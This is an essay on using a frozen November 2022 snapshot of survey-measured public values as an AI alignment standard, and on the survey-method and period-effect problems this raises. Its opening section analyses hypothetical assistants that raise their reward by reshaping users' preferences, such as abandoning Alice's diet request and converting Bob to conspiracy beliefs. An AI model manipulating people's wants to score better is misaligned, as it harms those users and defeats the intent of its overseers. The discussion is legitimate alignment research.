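# How the events of 2020–2022 would shape a frozen snapshot of public values

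## What is a frozen snapshot of public values, and why does its date matter?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences or values. Every alignment method needs a standard for how the system should behave. Because people disagree with one another and change their minds, choosing a standard means choosing whose values count and at what moment. A values snapshot fixes the moment by recording a public's values and attitudes at a set date, and developers would then use that record as an unchanging standard for an AI system. One proposal puts the date just before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text) reached a mass public. Chatbots released since then cannot have influenced the answers people gave to pollsters before that date.

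### How an AI can move its own target

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health troubles and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. It is already unclear which Alice the assistant should obey. Suppose also that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. The best policy for that objective is to ignore her original request and support the bad diet. Alice ends up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

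Even without malice or a bug, the assistant can raise its score by changing what Alice wants, because its score depends on her wants and its actions change them.

Carroll and colleagues formalize this by changing the standard model of a learning agent, in which a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores each move from one state of the world $s$ to the next $s'$ through an action $a$. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, meaning her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change $\theta$ as well as the world. The same step can then get different scores depending on which $\theta$ is used, so the developer has to choose. Four of the possible choices matter for the snapshot. In the table, $H$ is the number of steps, $\theta_0$ is the person at the start, $\theta_H$ is the person at the end, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy under which the AI does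 nothing.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system maximises | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The initial person | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | It can hold people to wants they have outgrown |
| The current person, at each step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The final person | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Any influence passes if the person approves afterwards |
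| The person who would have developed without the AI | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | It rules out improvement beyond the natural path and may still reward influence |

A second example, about a character named Bob, uses numbers to show how the current-person version fails. The AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further showing at +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so the best policy over any stretch longer than two steps is to convert him. A snapshot avoids this because the initial Bob does all the scoring, so the AI leaves him alone.

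If, instead, Bob already believed in conspiracies when someone recorded his preferences, a system that serves the initial Bob will keep him that way. If his beliefs change by chance, it will push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that measuring his preferences again from time to time may not help, since a Bob whose beliefs the system has preserved may ask to keep them. How well the initial-person rule works therefore depends on the person's state when their preferences were measured.

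An AI held to a fixed standard may still have reason to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he would score each step at −10 by his later values. Similarly, an AI judged by the public's 2022 answers would gain nothing by tampering with them, but it might gain a lot by pressing the public of 2030 to live by them.

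In principle, serving the person who would have developed without the AI is closer to what most people would want from a standard. But nobody can observe how a whole society would have developed without it. A snapshot is a crude substitute that takes people's values just before the disturbance and assumes they would not have changed. This approach has real flaws, but they aren't enough to rule out the initial-person rule, because its rivals are flawed too. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules of this kind and found that every one either erred towards rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable policy was to do nothing.

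### From one person to a public

What happens to Alice can happen to many people at once, even if no single system aims at it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's shared goals as emerging from conversation, the press, commerce and slow-moving institutions, and observes that AI now sits in the middle of those channels. People's goals can drift because AI increasingly mediates how they talk to one another, even if they never lose an argument to a machine. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, out-persuaded human opponents in debates when it had basic demographic details about them. Drift across a whole society is plausible, but the experiment measured only persuasion in single debates.

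No published work appears to argue for freezing public values at November 2022 in particular. The proposal is best understood as the collective version of the initial-person rule, with the public's survey answers from that date replacing $\theta_0$. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) does support some of its appeal. The paper lists six criteria for a good alignment target, including robustness, which means that a third party with ample resources should find it hard to influence the target. A fixed set of old survey answers meets that criterion about as well as anything could. It does worse on legitimacy, another of the six, which requires that the people affected by the model recognise and endorse the values behind it. Someone who was twelve in 2022 never answered the survey, and there are more such people each year.

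Most published arguments oppose freezing values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, warn that alignment to a snapshot risks misrepresenting people's longer-term commitments and values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor block legitimate ones; a frozen standard addresses only the first requirement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a general-purpose assistant can be aligned to preferences at all, because preferences shift with time and context. They propose aligning AI systems with norms for their social role, negotiated by the people concerned. *Position* (2026) flatly rejects binding AI to current values and favours the values people aspire to.

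The value of a snapshot from 2022 depends on how one expects public opinion to change afterward, because the snapshot excludes all later change regardless of its source. It loses something valuable if most of that is change the public would endorse on reflection, but it offers protection if much of it comes from AI systems that benefit from it.

Recommendation algorithms had already been influencing public opinion for years when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Kanwal and Tran point to an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions that people expressed, and to a trial before the 2018 American elections, in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarised. A snapshot from before ChatGPT's release is therefore free of the influence of chatbots, but not of recommendation algorithms.

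### What the record would consist of

In practice a snapshot would have to come from public opinion surveys, because no other source records what large, representative groups of people thought on a known date. Researchers already use such surveys to test language models, and their test sets show roughly what the snapshot would look like.

The best known is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The polls belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults across the United States who answer questionnaires online. They supply 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from guns to privacy to family life, with answers for the whole population and for 60 demographic groups. The researchers put each question to a model and read off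 the probability it gave to each answer option. This yields a distribution of answers, which they compared with the human one by the formula

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of answer options and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. A shift to a distant option counts for more than a shift to a neighbouring one. Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while one that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. The formula works for any two sets of answers, so it could also compare one public's answers in 2019 with its answers in 2022.

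Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models and found that on most topics the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. They warned that exactly matching the opinions of the American population may not be desirable, and offered their data as a probe, not as a benchmark for developers to optimise for indiscriminately. A values snapshot would use such data as a target for models to match.

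The earliest of OpinionQA's 15 polls began in spring 2017 and the latest in July 2021. Thirteen came before the pandemic and two during it, and all came before the events of 2022. Anyone who used OpinionQA unchanged as a pre-ChatGPT standard would be using answers mostly three to five years older than the chosen date.

The World Values Survey covers far more of the world. It has interviewed people about politics, religion and ethics in seven waves since 1981, with over 1,000 respondents per country. The latest wave covered 66 countries and regions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the survey to test which period's opinions language models reflect. They took the 75 opinion questions shared by waves 5 (2005–2009), 6 (2010–2014) and 7 (2017–2022). They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to state what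 percentage of people would choose each option, and scored the replies with the OpinionQA formula. For this comparison they kept only countries where the models' scores were within 0.02 of the score for the average of all human answers.

Both models were closest to the latest wave, and their scores for that wave also varied least between countries. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons: the people who rate model outputs during training are contemporaries, and the internet holds more text from recent years. The result is only suggestive, because it rests on three points in time and the filter appears to use wave 7 scores, which would tilt the comparison towards wave 7. If it holds, ordinary training pulls a model towards recent opinion, and keeping it at 2022 would take deliberate correction, with more needed each year. Liu and colleagues suppose that it is desirable for models to reflect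 contemporary opinion, an assumption the snapshot proposal rejects.

A single survey wave can also span several years. Wave 7 interviews took place in 2017 in the United States and in 2022 in Great Britain, so a table comparing the two countries compares one public before the pandemic with another two years into it.

### Values, attitudes and evaluations

The phrase "public values" covers different kinds of survey answers. A value, in the narrow sense, is a general priority. For example, the World Values Survey asks respondents to choose whether freedom or security is more important. An attitude is a view on an issue, as when Pew asks whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. An evaluation is a judgement of how an institution or its people behave, as when Pew asks how much confidence respondents have in scientists to act in the best interests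 of the public.

People's values and their evaluations of institutions probably change at different speeds. Kanwal and Tran, reviewing research in psychology and economics, describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and report that the abstract values are relatively persistent. An evaluation can change while the underlying values stay the same, because the institution has behaved differently or people have learned something about it. For example, a man who puts security first in both 2019 and 2022 may trust public health officials in one year and not the other.

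A snapshot compiled from existing surveys would include all three kinds unless its makers sorted them, and some of the answers would be odd to keep. Santurkar and colleagues report that one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Even a model that matched the public's true approval figure would preserve an opinion of one president at one time, which is a poor standard for anything an AI system does in 2030.

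### Why the date makes circumstances permanent

In an ordinary series of surveys, a bad year does little harm. Suppose 60% of a public usually gives some answer, a crisis raises the figure to 70%, and two years later it is back at 60%. If developers revised a standard with each new survey, it would be off by ten points for a while and then correct itself. If they froze it in the crisis year, it would be off by ten points for as long as the system ran. Survey researchers call this kind of change a period effect, meaning that current events affect people of all ages at about the same time. They can't tell from a single survey whether the change will fade. Later surveys would show this, but the proposal deliberately excludes answers from after November 2022. As in Bob's case, the rule would protect whatever state the public was in when it was applied.

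It would matter less if the chosen date had followed a quiet stretch. Four things make it a doubtful one:

- The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the international health emergency was still in force when ChatGPT appeared; it ended on 5 May 2023. The pandemic also disrupted the way pollsters reached people.
- Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, nine months before the release.
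- The United States Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established in 1973.
- Hostility between Republicans and Democrats has no single starting date, but it ran high through the presidential election of 3 November 2020, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, which took place 22 days before ChatGPT's release.

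## How can a passing reaction be told from a lasting change?

Any of those events could have changed the answers that a November 2022 snapshot would record. Telling whether a change faded or lasted requires some explanation of why a public's answers change.

### Age, cohort and period

An age effect comes from growing older. For example, people might warm to the idea that ageing parents should live with their grown children once their own parents are old. A cohort effect is a lifelong difference between people born at different times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, attribute most of the recent rise in American support for legal marijuana to younger generations replacing older ones. A period effect comes from current events. The recession that began in late 2007, for example, changed how Americans rated their chances of finding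 a good job.

The General Social Survey has questioned American adults since 1972. In *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, the statistician Allen Downey points out that, in its data, people in every birth cohort became more accepting of homosexuality as they got older. Older people are more likely than younger ones to disapprove of it, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that people grow less tolerant with age.

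Following cohorts over time does not fully solve the problem, because a cohort that grows ten years older also lives through ten years of events. The year of a survey always equals a respondent's year of birth plus her age, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two still. Suppose that acceptance of some practice rises by 1 point a year within every cohort, and that in any single survey each extra year of age goes with 0.5 points less acceptance. All three of these explanations fit the data perfectly:

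| Explanation | Each year of age | Each later year of birth | Each calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age does nothing | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Events have no lasting trend | +1 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Birth year does nothing | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

More surveys of the same kind would not help, since every row predicts the same answers for every person in every year. Researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, usually that one of the three effects is zero or has no long-run trend, as in the left-hand column. Any such assumption fixes in advance part of what they wanted to find out.

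This ambiguity affects steady trends much more than sudden jumps. People age at a constant rate and generations replace each other slowly, so if answers at every age jump from one spring to the next, the cause is a period effect, a change in the survey itself, or chance.

### Four parts of a measured answer

A simple model keeps these possibilities apart:

$$y_t = L_t + E_t + M_t + S_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the percentage a survey reports in year $t$. $L_t$ is the underlying level, which moves as younger generations replace older ones and as people permanently change their minds. $E_t$ is the reaction to current events. $M_t$ is the effect of the survey method. For example, people may admit an unpopular view on a web form that they would hide from an interviewer. $S_t$ is sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in the sample.

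Sampling error alone can make opinion appear to change. In May 2026 the polling company Gallup (2026) put each of its moral questions to about 750 adults, with a margin of error of 5 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such polls is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 7 points, so a change of 4 points from one year to the next may be only sampling error.

Pollsters see only $y_t$. They can shrink $S_t$ by interviewing more people, and they can estimate $M_t$ by asking the same question in two ways at the same time. Separating $E_t$ from $L_t$ takes later surveys, because reactions to an event can follow several courses. A transient shock fades. A level shift arrives with the event and stays, so that it becomes part of $L_t$. An event can also change the trend, setting off a movement that continues for years. With invented numbers, and with method and sampling error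 left out:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (event) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient shock | 60 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Level shift | 60 | 60 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Change of trend | 60 | 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 72 |

The rows are identical through 2022, so a snapshot taken then would record 63 in every case. By 2025 that figure would be 3 points too high after a transient shock, correct after a level shift and 9 points too low after a change of trend. No statistical method can distinguish the rows using only data up to 2022, so anyone who must choose between them in 2022 has to rely on what usually happens.

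### Do adults keep their new opinions?

Panel surveys are the best evidence on what usually happens. They interview the same people several times, which shows whether someone who changes her answer sticks to the new one. Kiley and Vaisey set out two models of what she might do. In the active updating model her answer starts from the last one and adds whatever has happened since:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}$$

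In the settled dispositions model she has a fixed tendency $U_i$, and events push her away from it only for the moment:

$$y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}$$

Imagine a woman who answers yes in 2006 and no in 2008. If she updates, the best guess for 2010 is no, and her answer from 2006 is of no further use. If she is settled, both earlier answers are equally good clues to her real position. Kiley and Vaisey turned this into a test by predicting the third answer from the first two:

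$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta y_{i1}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and $\phi$ is the share of the weight that falls on the more recent of the two. A $\phi$ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate more lasting change.

They ran the test on 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, using three panels that each interviewed people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the measures, about 40%, and most of the rest had a $\phi$ only a little above 0.5. Even a higher $\phi$ can mean little lasting change. The question of whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion had a $\phi$ of 0.62, higher than three quarters of the items. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their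 answer between the first and second interviews. If everyone's views were settled, about 129 of them would have repeated the new answer at the third interview by chance. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, seem to have changed for good. No measure in the study showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample.

Among the exceptions, confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government had the highest $\phi$, almost entirely because of the 2008 to 2012 panel, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. In that panel $\phi$ was 0.95; in the next one, which fell wholly within Obama's presidency, it was 0.57. Confidence in banks and expectations of finding a good job also moved more than most, in years that included a financial crisis. These items are evaluations or reports of circumstances, and they changed when what people were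 judging or reporting changed. Other evaluations were steadier, and more than half of the items on confidence in institutions showed no updating.

Attitudes toward gay rights were a notable exception. All six items on the subject showed updating, in a period when leading Democrats, including Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage and some Republican leaders followed. Kiley and Vaisey take this to mean that people revise their views on a prominent issue when political leaders visibly change theirs. Only 22 of the 108 items with any updating showed a consistent difference between younger and older adults, though on some of them, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of updating after age 30.

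If an event moves everybody in the same direction by the same amount, the shift goes into the constant $\alpha$ and leaves $\phi$ unchanged. This matters for a snapshot because a low $\phi$ cannot rule out that an event moved the whole public permanently. In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) partly filled this gap. They fitted models to all three answers at once instead of predicting only the last, and treated each item in each panel as a separate case, which gave 536 cases. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. A stricter model, which also assumed that the public's average answer never moved, still fitted 83% of the cases acceptably, so most averages hardly moved over four years. Lasting change seemed to be confined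 to major public events.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, objects that these conclusions rest on short panels, and that longer ones show attitudes changing after major life transitions. He proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change, and applies it to six long-running panels. The objection is fair, since four years is little time to detect slow change. But people go through life transitions in different years, so these transitions would rarely move a national average suddenly.

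When a national figure moves suddenly, it is sensible to assume by default that most of the change will fade. The years 2020 to 2022 are a severe test of that assumption, because they were full of major public events and the panel surveys that support it ended in 2014.

### When policy moves and people do not

Some answers shift for a reason that neither panel model describes well: the question compares what people want with what they have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied answers to whether the American government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and on five social programmes. He treated the public's relative preference $R$ as the gap between the level of policy it prefers, $P^*$, and the actual level, $P$. Changes in the answers then follow

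$$\Delta R_t = \Delta P^*_t - \Delta P_t$$

If the public's preferred defence budget is 100 and the actual budget is 90, many people say it is "too little". When the budget rises to 98, the gap shrinks from 10 to 2 and fewer people say so, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. A thermostat works in a similar way, keeping the heating on until the room is warm enough.

Wlezien could not observe $P^*$, so for defence he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for the threat they felt. He measured $R$ as the percentage saying the government spent "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much", in surveys from 1973 to 1991. As the model predicts, support for more spending fell after budget increases and rose after cuts, both for defence and across the social programmes.

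A lasting shift in answers is therefore not always a change in values. If policy moves to a new level and stays there, the answers stay at their new level too, which looks exactly like a level shift even though $P^*$ never moved. $P^*$ can also move while the answers stay the same. Wlezien and Soroka (2019) note in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* that American preferences for more welfare spending stayed fairly flat while the spending itself grew. By the equation, a constant gap with rising policy means that the preferred level was rising too.

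A snapshot's answers to such questions depend on the policies in place when it was taken. "Too little" in 2022 means too little compared with what the government was doing then, so an AI system that applied the answer in 2030 would support increasing something that might already have doubled.

Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that opinion works like a thermostat only on issues that divide the parties. They describe a separate class of cultural shifts, in which changing social values produce long trends in one direction.

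### A turning point that was invisible in 2022

The rise in acceptance of same-sex relations looked like a clear case of cultural change. The General Social Survey (variable *homosex*) asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. The share choosing "not wrong at all" was 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. Gallup asks each May whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, and the share saying they are rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022.

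| Year | General Social Survey: not wrong at all | Gallup: morally acceptable | Gallup: same-sex marriages should be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| 2019 | – | 63% | 63% |
| 2020 | – | 66% | 67% |
| 2021 | 62% | 69% | 70% |
| 2022 | 61% | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | – | 64% | 71% |
| 2024 | 55% | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | – | 64% | 68% |
| 2026 | – | 62% | 65% |

Anyone compiling a snapshot in November 2022 would have used Gallup's 71%, the highest figure in the series, and would have had no reason to think the rise was over. The General Social Survey's slight dip that year was not yet public and was small enough to be due to chance.

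The first reading after the peak was too little to go on, and it misled even a careful analyst. In July 2023, *Backlash of Homophobia?* (Downey 2023) examined Gallup's 7-point fall to 64%. Downey fitted a smooth trend to the series and measured how far past readings had strayed from it. He estimated that 1 point of the fall was a return to trend after an unusually high year and that 4 or 5 more were within the normal scatter, which left 1 or 2 points for a real and probably brief reaction to events. He also argued that generational replacement could hardly reverse, and he was ready to bet that the next reading would be at least 3 points higher. His arithmetic was reasonable, but the next two readings were both 64%, and the third was 62%.

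The 2024 figure from the General Social Survey comes from Max Ghenis's preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026). His figures for earlier years match the survey's raw counts, so he appears not to have weighted the sample to match the population. He found that acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group between 2021 and 2024, including from 79% to 69% among people under 30. Generational replacement cannot cause such a fall in three years, so the cause must be a period effect or a change of method. NORC, which runs the survey, conducted it mainly on the web in 2021 and through a mixture of web, telephone and face-to-face interviews in 2022 and 2024. The switch away from a mainly web survey is unlikely to explain the fall, because most of it came between 2022 and 2024, and acceptance also fell in Gallup's telephone poll.

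It is harder to say what kind of reaction this was. Gallup's moral question dropped once and then stayed nearly flat, like a level shift, while its marriage question has slid a little each year since 2023, like a change of trend. The Republican figures do not fit a third reading, that the episode was a transient upward shock in which acceptance of same-sex relations rose from 63% in 2019 for three unusual years and then went back. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Republicans who find same-sex relations acceptable has fallen 21 points since 2022, to 35%, back to where it was between 2005 and 2014. Independents fell by 8 points and Democrats hardly moved. In the General Social Survey the parties differed less, with Republicans down 7 points and Democrats down 5 between 2021 and 2024, so it is uncertain exactly how concentrated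 the decline was among Republicans.

*Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Cox, Grace and Shields, 2026) offers what is in effect a thermostatic explanation, in which Americans saw gay and lesbian people gain influence under the Biden administration and so felt less need for further measures. The share saying that the country should do more to secure equal rights for gay and lesbian people fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025. The explanation works well for this question, because the answer depends on the gap between what people want and current policy, but less well for the question of whether same-sex relations are morally acceptable, which does not mention policy. It would also predict some recovery after a less sympathetic administration took office in January 2025, but Gallup had found none by May 2026. Gallup notes that the decline coincided with a campaign by conservative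 leaders against diversity programmes. That would fit the earlier finding that people revise their views when their leaders do, this time in the opposite direction, though the timing alone does not prove it.

A trend can reverse even after years of matching forecasts. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed over 7 million tests of bias taken by American visitors to a research website. They found that trends from 2017 to 2020 had largely followed forecasts based on data from 2007 to 2016, despite the political turmoil. The next paper in the series, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, reports a reversal.

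Ghenis tested whether language models could do better, because he thinks forecasts of people's future values could guide AI alignment. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, six readings of the General Social Survey question, ending with 62% for 2021. Told to answer as a social scientist in 2021, the model forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 54.7%, about 14 points lower. Assuming no change from 2021 would have given an error of about 7 points.

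In a broader test, an older OpenAI model used 2010 figures to forecast 2024 answers to 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. Extrapolation helped where trends continued, although the model may have seen some of the later figures in training. Ghenis leans towards treating the 2024 fall as noise but concedes that nobody yet knows. GPT-4o forecast a recovery to 66% in 2030. Gallup's two readings since 2024 are evidence against the noise explanation.

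The makers of a snapshot could use such later readings to judge how unusual 2022 was, without adopting them as the standard. But people who had lived with chatbots for years would then help decide which of the 2022 answers to trust, and that would weaken the proposal's main appeal.

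## How far did the pandemic change the surveys themselves?

The pandemic may have changed Americans' opinions, and it certainly changed how researchers asked about them. Researchers therefore could not tell from a single new survey how much of any change in answers came from reactions to events and how much came from the new survey method.

The General Social Survey is the clearest example of a survey that changed during the pandemic. From 1972 to 2018, it mostly interviewed people face to face. In 2020, NORC, which runs the survey, could no longer send interviewers to people's homes, so it mailed invitations to a web questionnaire, offered the telephone as a second option, and collected answers between 1 December 2020 and 3 May 2021. In 2022, it resumed face-to-face interviews but kept the web questionnaire.

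| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Face to face | Web, some telephone | Face to face and web, some telephone |
| Response rate | 59.5% | 17.4% | 50.5% |
| Who in the household answers | An adult picked at random from a list | The adult with the latest birthday | An adult picked at random from a list |
| "Don't know" on opinion questions | Interviewers could record it | Not offered on the web | Interviewers could record it; not offered on the web |

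The General Social Survey's response rate was 70% or more from 1975 to 2012, according to *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey* by Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells. The 2022 response rate depends partly on weighting, because NORC sent interviewers to only about a fifth of the households that had ignored a first invitation to the web survey, and gave those households extra weight to represent the rest.

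NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021) warns that any change from earlier years may reflect a real change of opinion, the new methods, or both, and supplies a cautionary statement for researchers to include in their articles. NORC's *What's New in 2022* extends the warning to the 2022 data. NORC first released those data in May 2023, so the 2021 web survey would have been the latest available for a snapshot compiled in November 2022.

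### How the method changes the answer

People who seldom go to church may tell an interviewer that they go most weeks, because that seems respectable, but admit the truth on a web form. Pew Research Center (2021) found that Americans consistently looked less religious in its online panel than in its telephone polls, and named having an interviewer as one possible cause. People may also rate political opponents less harshly when speaking to an interviewer.

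The way answer options are presented can also affect the results. When the General Social Survey asks how many children are ideal for a family, web respondents see "as many as you want" as an option, but interviewers record it only if the respondent volunteers it. Interviewers have always been able to record "don't know", but in 2021 NORC removed it from opinion questions on the web and let people skip the question instead. Suppose 50 people in 100 favour a policy, 40 oppose it and 10 have no opinion. If 3 of those 10 skip the web question, 2 pick "favour" and 5 pick "oppose", opposition rises from 40 to 45 without anyone changing their mind.

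Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 183* includes a question on whether the United States should take its allies' interests into account even if that means compromising. In September 2019, 59% agreed by telephone and 68% on the web. Only 5% of the telephone sample gave no clear answer, so by a rough estimate missing answers explain at most five points of the nine-point gap. The rest must come from the interviewer, the way people took in the question, or differences between the samples. Another question, on whether openness to foreigners is essential to the nation, showed almost no gap that summer, with 62% by telephone and 64% on the web. Applying the same correction to every question would therefore make some results less accurate.

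Finally, the method affects who takes part. In the General Social Survey, the unweighted share of respondents identifying as Black fell from 16.4% in 2018 to 12.3% in 2021. In 2021, 50.8% of web respondents were married, compared with 40.3% of telephone respondents. People are unlikely to misstate whether they are married, so this gap probably reflects who chose each method. NORC weights its sample to match official population figures for education, sex, age, region, race and ethnicity. This corrects the proportion of graduates but cannot do the same for religious people, because the Census Bureau does not ask about religion.

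Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026), in *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, reviewed 90 experimental studies and found that changing the survey mode usually moved answers by less than 0.2 standard deviations. They call such effects small, but on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. A 0.2 standard deviation effect would then be 10 points, as large as many of the changes in opinion that researchers want to detect. Effects tended to be larger when only one of the two modes used an interviewer, when people read the question in one mode and heard it in the other, and when the subject was sensitive.

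### Did religion collapse in 2021?

The share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose from 23% in the 2018 General Social Survey to 29% in 2021. Strong affiliation and belief in the literal truth of the Bible had been fairly steady, but both fell sharply over the same period. A period effect seemed plausible, since the pandemic had closed churches and broken people's habits.

*Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* (Schnabel, Bock and Hout, 2024) argues that the apparent collapse came from the change of method. In 2020 NORC also tried to re-interview people who had answered the survey in person in 2016 and 2018, this time mainly on the web. Schnabel and his colleagues could therefore use these people's earlier answers to see what kind of people had dropped out. They found that the switch introduced a substantial bias by leaving out many of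 the most religious people. Losing believers at a higher rate than other people makes belief appear to decline even if nobody loses their faith.

Some people drop out of any follow-up, so the panel cannot show exactly how many believers the fresh 2021 sample missed. Tanenbaum and two colleagues, all NORC researchers, looked for the same bias in that sample and did not find it. They compared 2,216 people who completed the questionnaire on the day the invitation arrived with 200 who took at least 30 days, on the theory that late respondents resemble people who never respond. The two groups did not differ clearly in religious beliefs or habits.

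This is weaker evidence than the panel provides. A percentage based on 200 people has a margin of error of about 7 points, and all 200 eventually took part. People who would talk to an interviewer at the door but never fill in a web form appear in neither group. Tanenbaum and colleagues note that they had no information on the 82.6% who did not respond.

NORC also changed the question on religious affiliation in 2021, expanding it from five answer options to nine and simplifying its opening. So even the figures behind the rise from 23% to 29% come from different versions of the question.

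AEI's *Faith After the Pandemic* (2023) took the simpler approach of resurveying the same people in 2022, using the same method for each group as before the pandemic. Religious identity was largely stable, but attendance at services had fallen. Most of the 2021 drop in affiliation and belief was probably an artefact of the survey, but the pandemic probably did reduce churchgoing.

### What mixing the methods repaired

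In 2022 NORC ran an experiment to connect the old series with the new one. It randomly assigned households to be offered either an interviewer's visit or the web survey first. It then offered the other method to nonrespondents, but only to a subsample of those in the web-first group. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups on 177 attitude questions, which had 614 answer options in total.

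Among people who responded to the first method offered, 30% of the answers differed significantly between the two halves of the sample, some by more than 10 points. People who answered on the web were also more likely to be White, married and college-educated. Once the researchers added those who responded to the second method, under 4% of the answers differed significantly, about what chance alone would produce. Using both methods evidently reaches people whom either one alone would miss. But both halves then contained a mixture of web and face-to-face answers, so their agreement does not show that either is comparable with the face-to-face series that ended in 2018.

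NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* sorted 163 variables by how sensitive they seemed to the survey method, comparing web and face-to-face answers after adjusting for demographic differences. It classed 23 as likely to be sensitive and marked another 21 for further investigation. Web respondents expressed less confidence in education, Congress and medicine, though the question on confidence in science was in the less sensitive group. Web respondents also reported much less prayer and religious attendance, and more of them were independents who leaned to neither party. The question on same-sex relations was also in the less sensitive group, which is further reason to think that its fall after 2021 was real.

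These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the method because respondents partly chose how to answer. Someone who ignores a web invitation but lets an interviewer in may hold different views from someone who does the opposite.

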